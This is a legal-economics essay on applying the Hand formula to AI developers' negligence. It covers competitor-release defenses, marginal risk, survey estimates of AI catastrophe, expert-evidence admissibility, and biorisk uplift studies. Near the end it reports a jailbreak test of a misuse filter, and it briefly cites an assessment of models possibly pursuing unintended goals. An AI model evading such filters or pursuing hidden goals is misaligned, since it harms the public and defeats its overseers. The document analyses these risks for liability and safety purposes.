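Feldman and Kim distinguish three ways to treat the other party's conduct when applying the Hand formula. Their example is the accident with an expected loss of $100, which the victim can halve by spending $40 and the injurer can eliminate by spending $60.

Under the independent approach, the court judges each party without considering what the other did. This works when the other party's conduct cannot affect the result. In Feldman and Kim's example, either party could prevent the accident completely, and the court compares each party's cost with the full expected loss. The approach doesn't work for the $40 precaution, because the value of that precaution depends on whether the injurer has already eliminated the risk.

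The second approach takes the other party's actual conduct as given. If the injurer did nothing, the victim's $40 would have prevented $50 of expected harm, so the victim was negligent. If the injurer spent the $60, the victim's $40 would have prevented no further harm. Likewise, the injurer's precaution would have prevented $100 of expected harm if the victim did nothing, but only $50 if the victim spent $40, so an injurer who refused to spend $60 in that second case was not negligent.

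The third approach assumes the other party behaved efficiently, whatever it actually did. The cheapest way to deal with this accident is for the injurer to spend $60 and the victim to spend nothing. A court using this approach would therefore value the victim's precaution at nothing, even if the injurer was careless, and the injurer's precaution at $100, even if the victim had spent $40.

| Assumption about the other party | Value of the victim's $40 precaution | Value of the injurer's $60 precaution |
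|---|---|---|
| It took no precaution | $50 | $100 |
| It took its precaution | $0 | $50 |
| It behaved efficiently | $0 | $100 |

Economists have mostly used the third approach since Brown's 1973 article. Hand did not use it in *Carroll Towing*. He expected people shifting barges in a busy harbor to be careless sometimes, and he held the barge's owner responsible for not preparing for that. If he had assumed that the tug's crew would moor the barges properly, an attendant would have had nothing to do.

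According to Guttel, courts generally let people assume that others will be careful, but make exceptions for carelessness that people ought to expect. A driver has to try to avoid a car on the wrong side of the road, and an employer has to guard against workers' mistakes. In *Davis*, the case about the train horn, Posner wrote that defendants may have to protect negligent people when negligence is likely or protection is very cheap. Courts are much less willing to require protection for someone who was careless on purpose to push the cost of prevention onto others.

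For an AI developer, the baseline should usually include the misuse and mistakes it had reason to expect. The developer can't treat a filter as worthless by assuming that every user will obey the terms of service.

### "A rival would have released it anyway"

The choice between these approaches matters a great deal if a developer argues that withholding a dangerous model would have been pointless because a competitor was about to release a similar one.

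Suppose a developer could have removed a dangerous capability from its model for $5 million. By leaving it in, the developer gave criminals a 2 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage. If no other model had the capability, removing it would have been worth $20 million. Now suppose there was a 90 percent chance that a rival would have released an equally dangerous model and that the same criminals would have used it with the same success. If h is the reduction in risk with no rival and s is the chance of a complete replacement, then

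ΔP = h × (1 − s).

In this case ΔP is 2 × 0.1, or 0.2 percentage points, so the precaution was worth only $2 million. If the court takes the rival's likely conduct as given, the developer was not negligent.

A court that assumed the rival would act efficiently would reach the opposite result. If both companies removed the capability at $5 million each, they would spend $10 million to prevent $20 million of expected harm. An efficient rival would therefore remove it too, and the defendant's precaution would be worth the full $20 million.

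A good reason to prefer the second answer is that two companies could otherwise each point to the other's expected release, and neither would be negligent for releasing a capability that was clearly worth removing. The cases Guttel collects also give the defendant little support, because they treat the carelessness of others as a reason for a defendant to take more care, while this defense treats it as a reason to take less. But the defendant's claim may be true. If a rival would have released the same capability the next day, the precaution would have protected almost nobody, and the Hand formula is supposed to stop courts from requiring expensive precautions with so little benefit.

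Even a court that accepted the argument should ask for a lot of evidence that the rival's model was about as capable and no better protected, and that the people who caused the harm could have got it in time. If the rival was six months behind, withholding the model would have given companies six more months, in which they could have repaired some of their systems. The defendant also has to consider the harm to this particular plaintiff, because a rival's release might make it very likely that somebody would suffer a major cyberattack without making it likely that this plaintiff would.

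The argument does not work against many other precautions. In the example of the escaped computer worm, a competitor's work on a similar model makes no difference, because the competitor would not have released that worm that afternoon.

### The Dutch climate cases

Dutch courts have considered similar arguments about greenhouse gases, although under human rights law and the Dutch civil duty of care rather than the Hand formula. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch government argued that the country's share of world emissions was too small for further cuts to make much difference. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that each country is responsible for its own part, whatever other countries do, and that no reduction is negligible. It upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

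In *Milieudefensie v. Shell*, an environmental group persuaded a district court in 2021 to order Shell to cut its net emissions by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030, including emissions from the fuel it sells. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found no adequate basis for imposing a particular percentage on one company. It also thought an order covering customers' emissions would be ineffective, because Shell could comply by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, which other companies would then sell instead. Milieudefensie took the case to the Supreme Court in 2025.

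The two arguments have different implications for ΔP. The Dutch government argued that its contribution was small, but a small ΔP can still justify a precaution when the loss is enormous. Shell argued that competitors would cancel out the reduction, which would make ΔP zero. The appeal court accepted this for reselling, where a competitor can sell the same fuel. The argument is weaker for producing new oil, since competitors may not replace all of it.

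AI companies differ in a similar way. If a website stops hosting a model that anyone can already download elsewhere, other sites will probably supply the identical file. A company deciding whether to release the first model with some dangerous capability can't assume a replacement will appear.

### Risks that the precaution adds

A precaution can prevent one accident and cause another. Perry (2023), in *Harmful Precautions*, argues that courts and scholars have mostly left such side effects out of the Hand formula when they fall on people other than the defendant. In the example of the bus full of doctors, slowing down gains the pedestrians $500 but loses the patients $480. The net gain of $20 is less than the $50 it costs the driver to slow down.

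One can instead add the $480 to the driver's burden, with the same result as long as nobody counts it twice. Posner favored this method in *Halek v. United States* (1999), remarking that a precaution's tendency to cause another type of accident should count as a cost of the precaution. The remark did not affect the outcome, because the defendant had not claimed that its precaution would hurt anyone. The court in *Cooley*, the case about the fallen power line, had already weighed a side effect of this kind.

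Perry would count side effects only if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen them. Otherwise a defendant could skip a precaution for no good reason and then search for some harm the precaution would have caused.

If a precaution's side effect is the same kind of harm the precaution is supposed to prevent, it is simplest to include that effect in ΔP. Suppose a filter on malicious code lowers the chance of a major cyberattack by 0.5 percentage points by obstructing criminals, but raises it by 0.2 points by obstructing security researchers, who then find fewer weaknesses in their own systems. ΔP, the net reduction, is 0.3 points. If the second effect were larger than the first, ΔP would be negative and the filter would not be worth having even if it were free. Delaying a release could also backfire if users switched to a more dangerous model in the meantime. An expert who has measured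 only how many malicious requests the filter blocks has not estimated the added risk from obstructing researchers.

### The other meaning of "marginal risk"

People who debate open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, often talk about "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to that from existing tools such as search engines and earlier models. AI developers make similar comparisons in their safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. Marginal risk differs from ΔP, which is the risk that a particular precaution removes.

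Suppose criminals using existing tools have a 5 percent chance of causing a major cyberattack this year, and releasing a new model raises the chance to 6 percent. The model's marginal risk is one percentage point. If the developer could have added a filter that would have kept the chance to 5.7 percent, the filter's ΔP is 0.3 points. Using the model's marginal risk as ΔP would make the filter look more than three times as valuable as it is, and using the total risk of 6 percent would make it look twenty times as valuable.

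Withholding a model altogether reduces risk by the model's full marginal risk, meaning all the risk it adds, but the burden then includes everything the developer and its users would have gained from the model. A lesser safeguard, such as a filter on the model, normally can't remove more risk than the model adds. One exception is when a developer shares what it learns about attackers with other companies, which reduces the risk from their models as well.

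A developer that can show its model added almost no risk therefore has a strong argument that an omitted filter would have reduced the risk very little. But how much risk a model added depends on which earlier models the developer counts as already existing. If ten companies release models one after another and each adds half a percentage point, the chance of an attack rises from 5 to 10 percent, while every company truthfully reports a marginal risk of half a point. A half-point increase in the chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $5 million, so each company would have been negligent for omitting a $1 million safeguard that prevented the increase.

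## What headline estimates measure and why they cannot be entered as P

The best-known estimates of AI risk give the probability of a disaster from all AI systems together, usually over decades. A lawsuit concerns one company's conduct over a few months or years, so a headline estimate would rarely be the right number even if P were the total risk rather than the change in risk from a precaution.

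### The main published estimates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. According to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", who are people with strong records at predicting short-run events. They made individual forecasts and then tried to persuade one another in teams. In the tournament, extinction meant a fall in world population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) cite the tournament in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* for a roughly 3 percent chance of extinction from AI this century. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and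 timelines* reports that the superforecasters thought the near-term danger was tiny.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it asked them how likely progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for the 1,321 researchers who answered that version of the question. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about a tenth replied. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

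Two newer projects also cover smaller disasters. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a survey of the institute's standing expert panel in May and June 2026.

| Survey | Outcome caused by AI | Period | Answer |
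|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2030 | 0.0001% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity dead | By 2030 | 0.01% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No end date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
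| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities | Five years | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Median 62% |

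The means and medians in the AI Impacts surveys differ so much because some researchers gave very high answers. Across three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

Estimates also vary with the wording of the question. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a mean probability of 9 percent for an "extremely bad" result, such as extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 percent for a version that asked about extinction within 100 years. A lawyer could therefore take 9, 14.4 or 16.2 percent from the same year's research.

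Individuals disagree far more than these averages suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that people define "doom" differently. In interviews Palisade Research published in 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and does not claim they are representative.

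AI models give similar figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models gave a median answer of 10 percent to the AI Impacts question. The middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among human experts. But the models were probably trained on published polls, so an expert witness can't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

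### Extinction leaves nobody to sue

Nobody can bring a lawsuit after human extinction. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes this point in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, and adds that ordinary damages would also fail for some lesser disasters, because courts might stop functioning or the company might be unable to pay. He thinks that killing a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and leave most of the damages uncollected.

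Any case that reaches a court will therefore concern a disaster smaller than extinction, and its probability can be very different. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction, which would require some further mechanism to kill all the survivors. The AI Impacts figures are even harder to use because they combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. Disempowered people might still be alive to sue, but the survey doesn't show how much of the 10 percent is for disempowerment.

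A plaintiff might reply that a test which prevents small accidents also lowers the chance of extinction, and that both benefits should count. That is reasonable economics, but courts generally hold a negligent defendant liable only for the kinds of harm that made its conduct risky. If the test was worth its cost only because it might have prevented extinction, someone who suffered an unrelated and much smaller injury could still lose the case.

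### Which years and whose systems

The relevant period in a lawsuit is the time when the precaution would have protected people. For a pre-release test, this might be the year or two that the model was in use. AI Impacts gave no end date in its main question, so a researcher could answer 10 percent while thinking the risk this year was close to zero.

People also confuse the time periods when they repeat the estimates. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent "within the next decade", or by about 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes this correctly in the body but has "this decade" in the summary at the top, which would leave only about four years.

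Dividing a long-run estimate evenly among the years doesn't solve the problem, because the result can be too low or too high depending on how quickly one expects AI to improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. An even split would put about 0.6 percent of that before the end of 2030, but the same experts gave 1 percent. If progress is slow, they gave 2 percent by 2100. An even split would put about 0.12 percent of that before the end of 2030, but they gave 0.08 percent.

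Headline estimates also cover every developer, including companies that do not exist yet, and models that nobody has built. Hubinger's 10 percent is an example. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that in a follow-up he described the risk from current models as "low". He was worried about a future superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. If a plaintiff suing over a current model quoted his 10 percent, the defendant could respond that he considered the risk from current models low.

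Weil says a jury should ask how great a risk the people who trained and deployed this particular system should have thought they were taking when they made those decisions, not "the global probability that human extinction will be caused by an AI system". He was discussing punitive damages, but the point applies equally to breach. He would let jurors learn something from how the system failed, as long as they remember that the developer did not know in advance that it would fail that way.

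### How the harm comes about

A precaution usually works against some causes of harm and not others. A filter on malicious code can stop a criminal from using a model to write a worm, but it can't stop the same model from making a mistake while running a power grid. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The 62 percent figure includes both, as well as accidents with military systems and vehicles.

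Saeri and colleagues come closer to what a court needs because they asked separately about 24 types of risk, but the types overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under "dangerous capabilities" or under "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding the two figures would count some disasters twice. Their definition of a catastrophe is also so broad that one expert may have been thinking of a million deaths and another of a financial crash that cost $100 billion and killed nobody.

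### Precautions that forecasters have already assumed

To estimate total risk, forecasters have to guess which safeguards companies and governments will adopt. Williams lists this as a limitation of the 2022 tournament, whose organizers asked for "all-things-considered" estimates. The forecasts are therefore averages over futures with a given safeguard and futures without it. If q is the probability that forecasters assign to the safeguard's adoption, their total is

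T = q × P1 + (1 − q) × P0.

Suppose a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening without a safeguard and a 1 percent chance with it, and forecasters are 90 percent sure that the developer will adopt it. Their estimate of the total risk is then 1.9 percent. By the time of the trial, everyone knows the developer did not adopt the safeguard, so P0 is 10 percent and ΔP is 9 percentage points. Entering the published 1.9 percent as P would understate the safeguard's benefit by a factor of almost five, although entering a published total usually exaggerates the benefit of a precaution.

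The wording of the question can change what people assume about safeguards. Before a public event at Harvard, the organizers gave the audience a version of the AI Impacts question that included "unimpeded" in a parenthetical, and the average answer was 50.5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions the added word as one possible reason why this was so much higher than the researchers' 16.2 percent. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so the comparison doesn't show how much difference the word made.

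Saeri and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by using a much clearer baseline. They told experts to assume that organizations and governments would continue their current practices but add no further AI-specific safeguards. They also asked about a world with more safeguards, and comparing the two scenarios comes closer to ΔP. However, the baseline describes society as a whole, not the practices of one defendant.

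### From a century to one deployment

An expert could try to correct for all these mismatches by narrowing a headline estimate to the part that concerns the defendant. The table does this for a developer that skipped a test for dangerous misuse before releasing a model for one year. Every number in it is invented, including the starting figure.

| Assumption | Share kept | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
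| AI from any developer causes a catastrophe by 2100, given that this developer skips the test | | 10% |
| The catastrophe leaves survivors and working courts | 80% | 8% |
| It comes from the year in which this model is in use | 1% | 0.08% |
| It comes from this developer's systems | 25% | 0.02% |
| It comes from this model and not the developer's others | 50% | 0.01% |
| It comes from the kind of misuse the test looks for | 40% | 0.004% |

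The result is one chance in 25,000, which is 2,500 times smaller than the headline figure. It is still P0 for one route to harm. To get ΔP, the expert would have to estimate how much of that risk the test would have removed.

The result is also very sensitive to the two assumed shares. If 5 percent of the risk came from that year instead of 1 percent, and half of it from this developer instead of a quarter, the answer would be ten times higher. If the shares were 0.2 percent and 12.5 percent, it would be ten times lower. Nobody has good evidence for choosing among these numbers. The shares may not be well defined either, because a disaster could require models from two companies and would then count toward both companies' shares.

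An expert who knew enough about the model to fill in the last three rows could probably estimate its risk directly from what it could do, who had access to it and what other safeguards it had, so the headline figure would add very little.

### Total risk as a ceiling

Total risk does have one sound use in the formula. A precaution can't remove more risk than there is, so ΔP can't be larger than P0. If the burden of a precaution is greater than P0 × L, the precaution fails the Hand test, and nobody needs to estimate how well it would have worked.

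Suppose a customer service model had at most a 1 percent chance, over its whole deployment, of causing an outage that would cost $2 billion. The expected loss is at most $20 million. Under the formula, a developer that declined to spend $50 million on a test to prevent the outage would not be negligent, even if the test would have worked perfectly. The same limit applies to a precaution that makes accidents less severe, like the coal railroad's water tank, because no precaution can reduce the expected loss below zero.

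The total must be for the same event, period and defendant, and it must be the risk without the precaution. In the example where forecasters expected the developer to adopt the safeguard, the published total was 1.9 percent and ΔP was 9 points, so the published total was not a ceiling. A defendant also has to count every loss the precaution would have prevented. If the $50 million test would have caught privacy leaks as well as outages, the ceiling has to include the expected loss from leaks.

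The ceiling helps defendants in ordinary cases but is almost useless for catastrophes. In the AXRP interview, the host uses $10 million as a rough figure for the value American regulators place on a life, and Weil replies that tort awards tend to be somewhat lower. At $10 million each, 800 million deaths would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. Multiplying that by the 0.004 percent in the table gives a ceiling of $320 billion, which would rule out hardly any precaution an AI company could take. The dispute would then be about whether the precaution would have worked.

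### An extinction estimate is no ceiling for smaller accidents

Defendants can misuse headline estimates too. A company might cite a forecaster who gives a 0.1 percent chance of extinction and argue that its model had at most a 0.1 percent chance of hurting anyone. This is wrong because an AI system can hurt people in many ways without causing extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey shows how much estimates depend on the severity of the event. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date, the median was 1 percent if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. The superforecasters on the panel gave the smaller event a 70 percent chance. In 2022, an earlier group of superforecasters had put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million.

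An extinction estimate is closer to a floor for the probability of an event that kills at least 50 people. Extinction is one such event, so the broader category must be at least as likely, provided both estimates cover the same systems and period. But the estimate doesn't set a floor for a particular kind of accident. The chance that a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice about her seizure medicine could be higher or lower than anyone's estimate of extinction, and experts on one may know very little about the other.

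### Whether a jury should hear the estimate

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. The side that calls an expert must show that the testimony will more likely than not help the jury decide a fact in dispute, that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

The Supreme Court explained the first requirement in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Court said that testimony must "fit" the question the jury has to answer. An astronomer's knowledge of the moon's phases could help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but would not normally help it decide whether someone behaved irrationally that night. When the case went back to the Ninth Circuit, the court excluded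 most of the families' experts, partly because their testimony did not fit. The families had to prove that the drug had probably caused the defects, and evidence that it raised the risk somewhat did not answer that question.

*General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) concerned an electrician with lung cancer who had worked around chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had developed a different cancer after massive doses. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could exclude the testimony because there was "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

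An expert who concludes from a 10 percent chance of extinction that skipping a test was unreasonable leaves a similar gap. The estimate covers a different event, a much longer period and every AI developer in the world, and contains no information about the test. The expert could fill the gap with a chain of shares like the one above, but the judge could then ask for the evidence behind each share. Survey averages also have a reliability problem. Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

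These federal rules do not bind the San Francisco court handling the coordinated suits against OpenAI, but California judges have a similar power to exclude speculative opinions. The state's Supreme Court described that power in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), drawing partly on *Joiner*.

Some judges would let the jury hear the estimate and leave the defendant to attack it. *Daubert* recommends cross-examination and contrary evidence for testimony that is shaky but admissible. Weil expects experts on both sides to argue about the size of the risk when juries set damages. He is not very worried about rough answers, as long as jurors are not "systematically biased in one direction or the other". That condition is a good reason to keep total risk out of the breach question, because jurors who use total risk as P will usually overvalue the precaution, and their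 errors will not cancel out across cases.

The best argument for admitting headline estimates is that they bear on foreseeability. A defendant is not negligent for failing to guard against a danger that nobody could have expected, as with the frozen hydrants in *Blyth*. If an AI developer claims that it had no reason to think its systems could be dangerous, a plaintiff should be able to show that half of the researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. The accuracy of the 10 percent figure matters less here, because the plaintiff is only showing that the developer had a warning.

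Statements by a developer's staff are stronger evidence of this kind. Under the federal rules, a plaintiff can generally use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerned the employee's job and was made while the employee worked there. Hubinger's post would probably qualify in a suit against Anthropic. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" might not, because he posted it after resigning from Anthropic.

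But a warning about one danger does not make every other danger foreseeable. A developer with good reason to worry about a future superintelligence may have no reason to expect its current model to give a patient bad advice about her medicine. Jurors who hear an estimate of the probability of human extinction may also punish the company for that risk. Federal judges can exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value, or admit it and instruct jurors to consider it only in deciding what was foreseeable.

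A company's assessment of its own current models would usually be better evidence of what it could foresee. In August 2026, according to International Business Times, Anthropic assessed whether its models might come to pursue unintended goals and exploit the systems of a powerful organization. It called the risk low but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

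## Estimating what a precaution would have changed

A company's assessment of its own models usually describes P0, the risk they pose with the safeguards it already has. To get ΔP, an expert also has to estimate P1, the risk with the missing precaution in place. There have been no AI catastrophes to count, so the expert has to work from indirect evidence, mainly forecasts, laboratory trials, tests of safeguards and records of smaller failures. Much of the best evidence concerns biological weapons, while the records of failures concern AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

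### Forecasts with and without safeguards

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* came close to publishing values for P0 and P1. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached various capabilities, and if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

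| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, but the safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers about AI capabilities. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, found that OpenAI's o3 model already had. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the experts' own figure for conditions in mid-2025 was 1.5 percent, not 0.3 percent.

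Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's rules. Major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

With AI that can help half of non-experts make influenza, the annual probability of an epidemic is 1.25 percent without the safeguards (P0) and 0.4 percent with them (P1). ΔP is therefore 0.85 percentage points, a relative reduction of 68 percent. The 1.5 percent figure belongs to a different scenario, so it can't be used as P0 here. Since the epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, each percentage point removed prevents at least 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the safeguards prevent at least 850. At $10 million a life, that is worth at least $8.5 billion a year. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, using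 1.25 percent as P would credit the safeguards with preventing 1,250 expected deaths a year, 400 more than they would prevent.

These are medians, and the difference between two medians need not equal the median expert's estimate of the difference. A more serious problem is that a conditional forecast can reflect more than the causal effect of the condition. If you tell forecasters that major economies have made DNA screening compulsory, they may infer that those governments are also spending more on disease surveillance, or that a frightening incident persuaded them to act. The lower forecast then reflects those things too. A court needs the effect of the safeguard alone, so an expert who commissions new forecasts should tell the forecasters to hold everything else fixed.

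### From the whole industry to one developer

No AI company could have adopted this package by itself. A developer can't require DNA companies to screen orders, and it can't keep its competitors' weights private. The 0.85 points are the effect of everyone acting together.

Dividing the reduction among the companies doesn't work either. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and a person who wants to misuse one can easily switch to another. If none of the five has a good filter, the first company to add one barely reduces the risk, because misusers switch to the other four. If four already have one, the fifth company's filter removes the last easy option, and its ΔP may be nearly as large as the effect of all five filters. The same filter at the same price could therefore fail the Hand test for the first company and pass it for the last.

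A filter's value can also disappear over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, warns that technical safeguards may become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without them. An expert estimating ΔP for a filter should say how many months the filter would have provided protection before that happened.

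### Building an estimate from its parts

An expert can instead divide the route to a catastrophe into stages and estimate each stage separately. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. The model has six parameters:

- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
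- what share the authorities or other defenses would stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people an epidemic would kill

Righetti estimates that, without help from more advanced AI, the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 1.4 percent. In another scenario, AI can teach laboratory skills well enough that an additional 10 percent of people with science degrees can synthesize influenza, and it can also help plan an attack. The estimate then rises to about 1 percent, with a range of 0.15 to 13 percent. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1 percent for the first scenario and 0.6 percent for the second.

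The increase of 0.85 points is the risk that a capability adds when nobody takes further measures against it, so it is roughly the most that a safeguard on the AI could remove. It covers only lone attackers. The reduction in the Forecasting Research Institute's study happens to be the same size, but it is a different measure.

This method lets an expert show where a safeguard acts. A filter would lower the share of people who can make a virus, while DNA screening would raise the share who are stopped. Righetti's figures also suggest that a filter most needs to stop people with little laboratory experience, who account for most of the added risk in the model. AI doubles the share of people with doctorates in laboratory biology who could make a virus, from 20 to 40 percent. For people with bachelor's degrees in science, the share rises from 1 to 11 percent, and Righetti assumes that the share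 who would try also doubles, for a combined 22-fold increase.

Several of these numbers are educated guesses about things that have hardly ever happened, which weakens the estimate. Breaking an estimate into parts lets the other side's expert say which part is wrong, though it does not make the estimate more accurate.

### A trial with and without AI

Researchers can test whether AI can teach laboratory skills to beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

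Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on most tasks, including growing human cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. It also got further through nearly every procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a model they chose after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

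The AI models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the software that blocks dangerous requests and answers. This makes the trial useful for estimating ΔP, because the AI group shows what novices can do without a filter, and the internet group shows roughly what they could do if a filter refused every relevant question. If AI multiplies the chance of success by u, even a perfect filter can remove only 1 − 1/u of the successes, because people who would have succeeded with the internet alone will still succeed. That share is 30 percent if u is 1.42 and 62 percent if u is 2.62.

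Hong and colleagues' trial is good evidence against a very large effect on beginners in 2025, but weak evidence about anything smaller. They had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A defendant who cited it as proof that a filter would have done nothing would be overstating the result.

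The trial also might not apply to a particular lawsuit. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they did not test experienced biologists. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, since models and users will both improve. A plaintiff suing over a model released in late 2026 would argue that both had already improved since the trial.

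### From laboratory skill to an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute used the trial to study how much such results should change estimates of catastrophe. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish. The superforecasters came closest to the actual results, at 8 and 16 percent respectively, and the virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent.

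The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. After they learned the results, the median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 30 did not change their estimate.

Parry and colleagues then asked what the forecasters would think if a future trial found a fivefold effect, with 25 percent of the AI group succeeding and 5 percent of the internet group. The median risk of an outbreak rose to 0.7 percent, roughly double. A perfect filter would remove 80 percent of the successes in such a trial. If it returned the outbreak risk to 0.3 percent, it would remove only 57 percent of that risk, because outbreaks have causes other than novices with chatbots. (The count of 1,000 deaths per percentage point doesn't strictly carry over to this survey, since an outbreak can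 qualify on damage alone.)

Before the trial's results came out, a developer deciding whether to add a filter could have consulted these same experts, who wrongly predicted that AI would more than double novices' success. If the filter was worth its cost on that evidence, the later results are not a defense to breach, although they might help the developer argue that omitting the filter caused no injury.

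### Tests of misuse filters

AI companies test filters by counting how often people, or other AI models, can get harmful answers past them. In early 2025 Anthropic tested a filter against 10,000 AI-generated jailbreak attempts. The filter reduced the share that worked from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that current safeguards vary widely in effectiveness, and that some are weaker on models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

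r is the reduction in the chance of the harm, which can be very different from the reduction in harmful answers. If a filter cut harmful answers by 90 percent, r may not be 90 percent.

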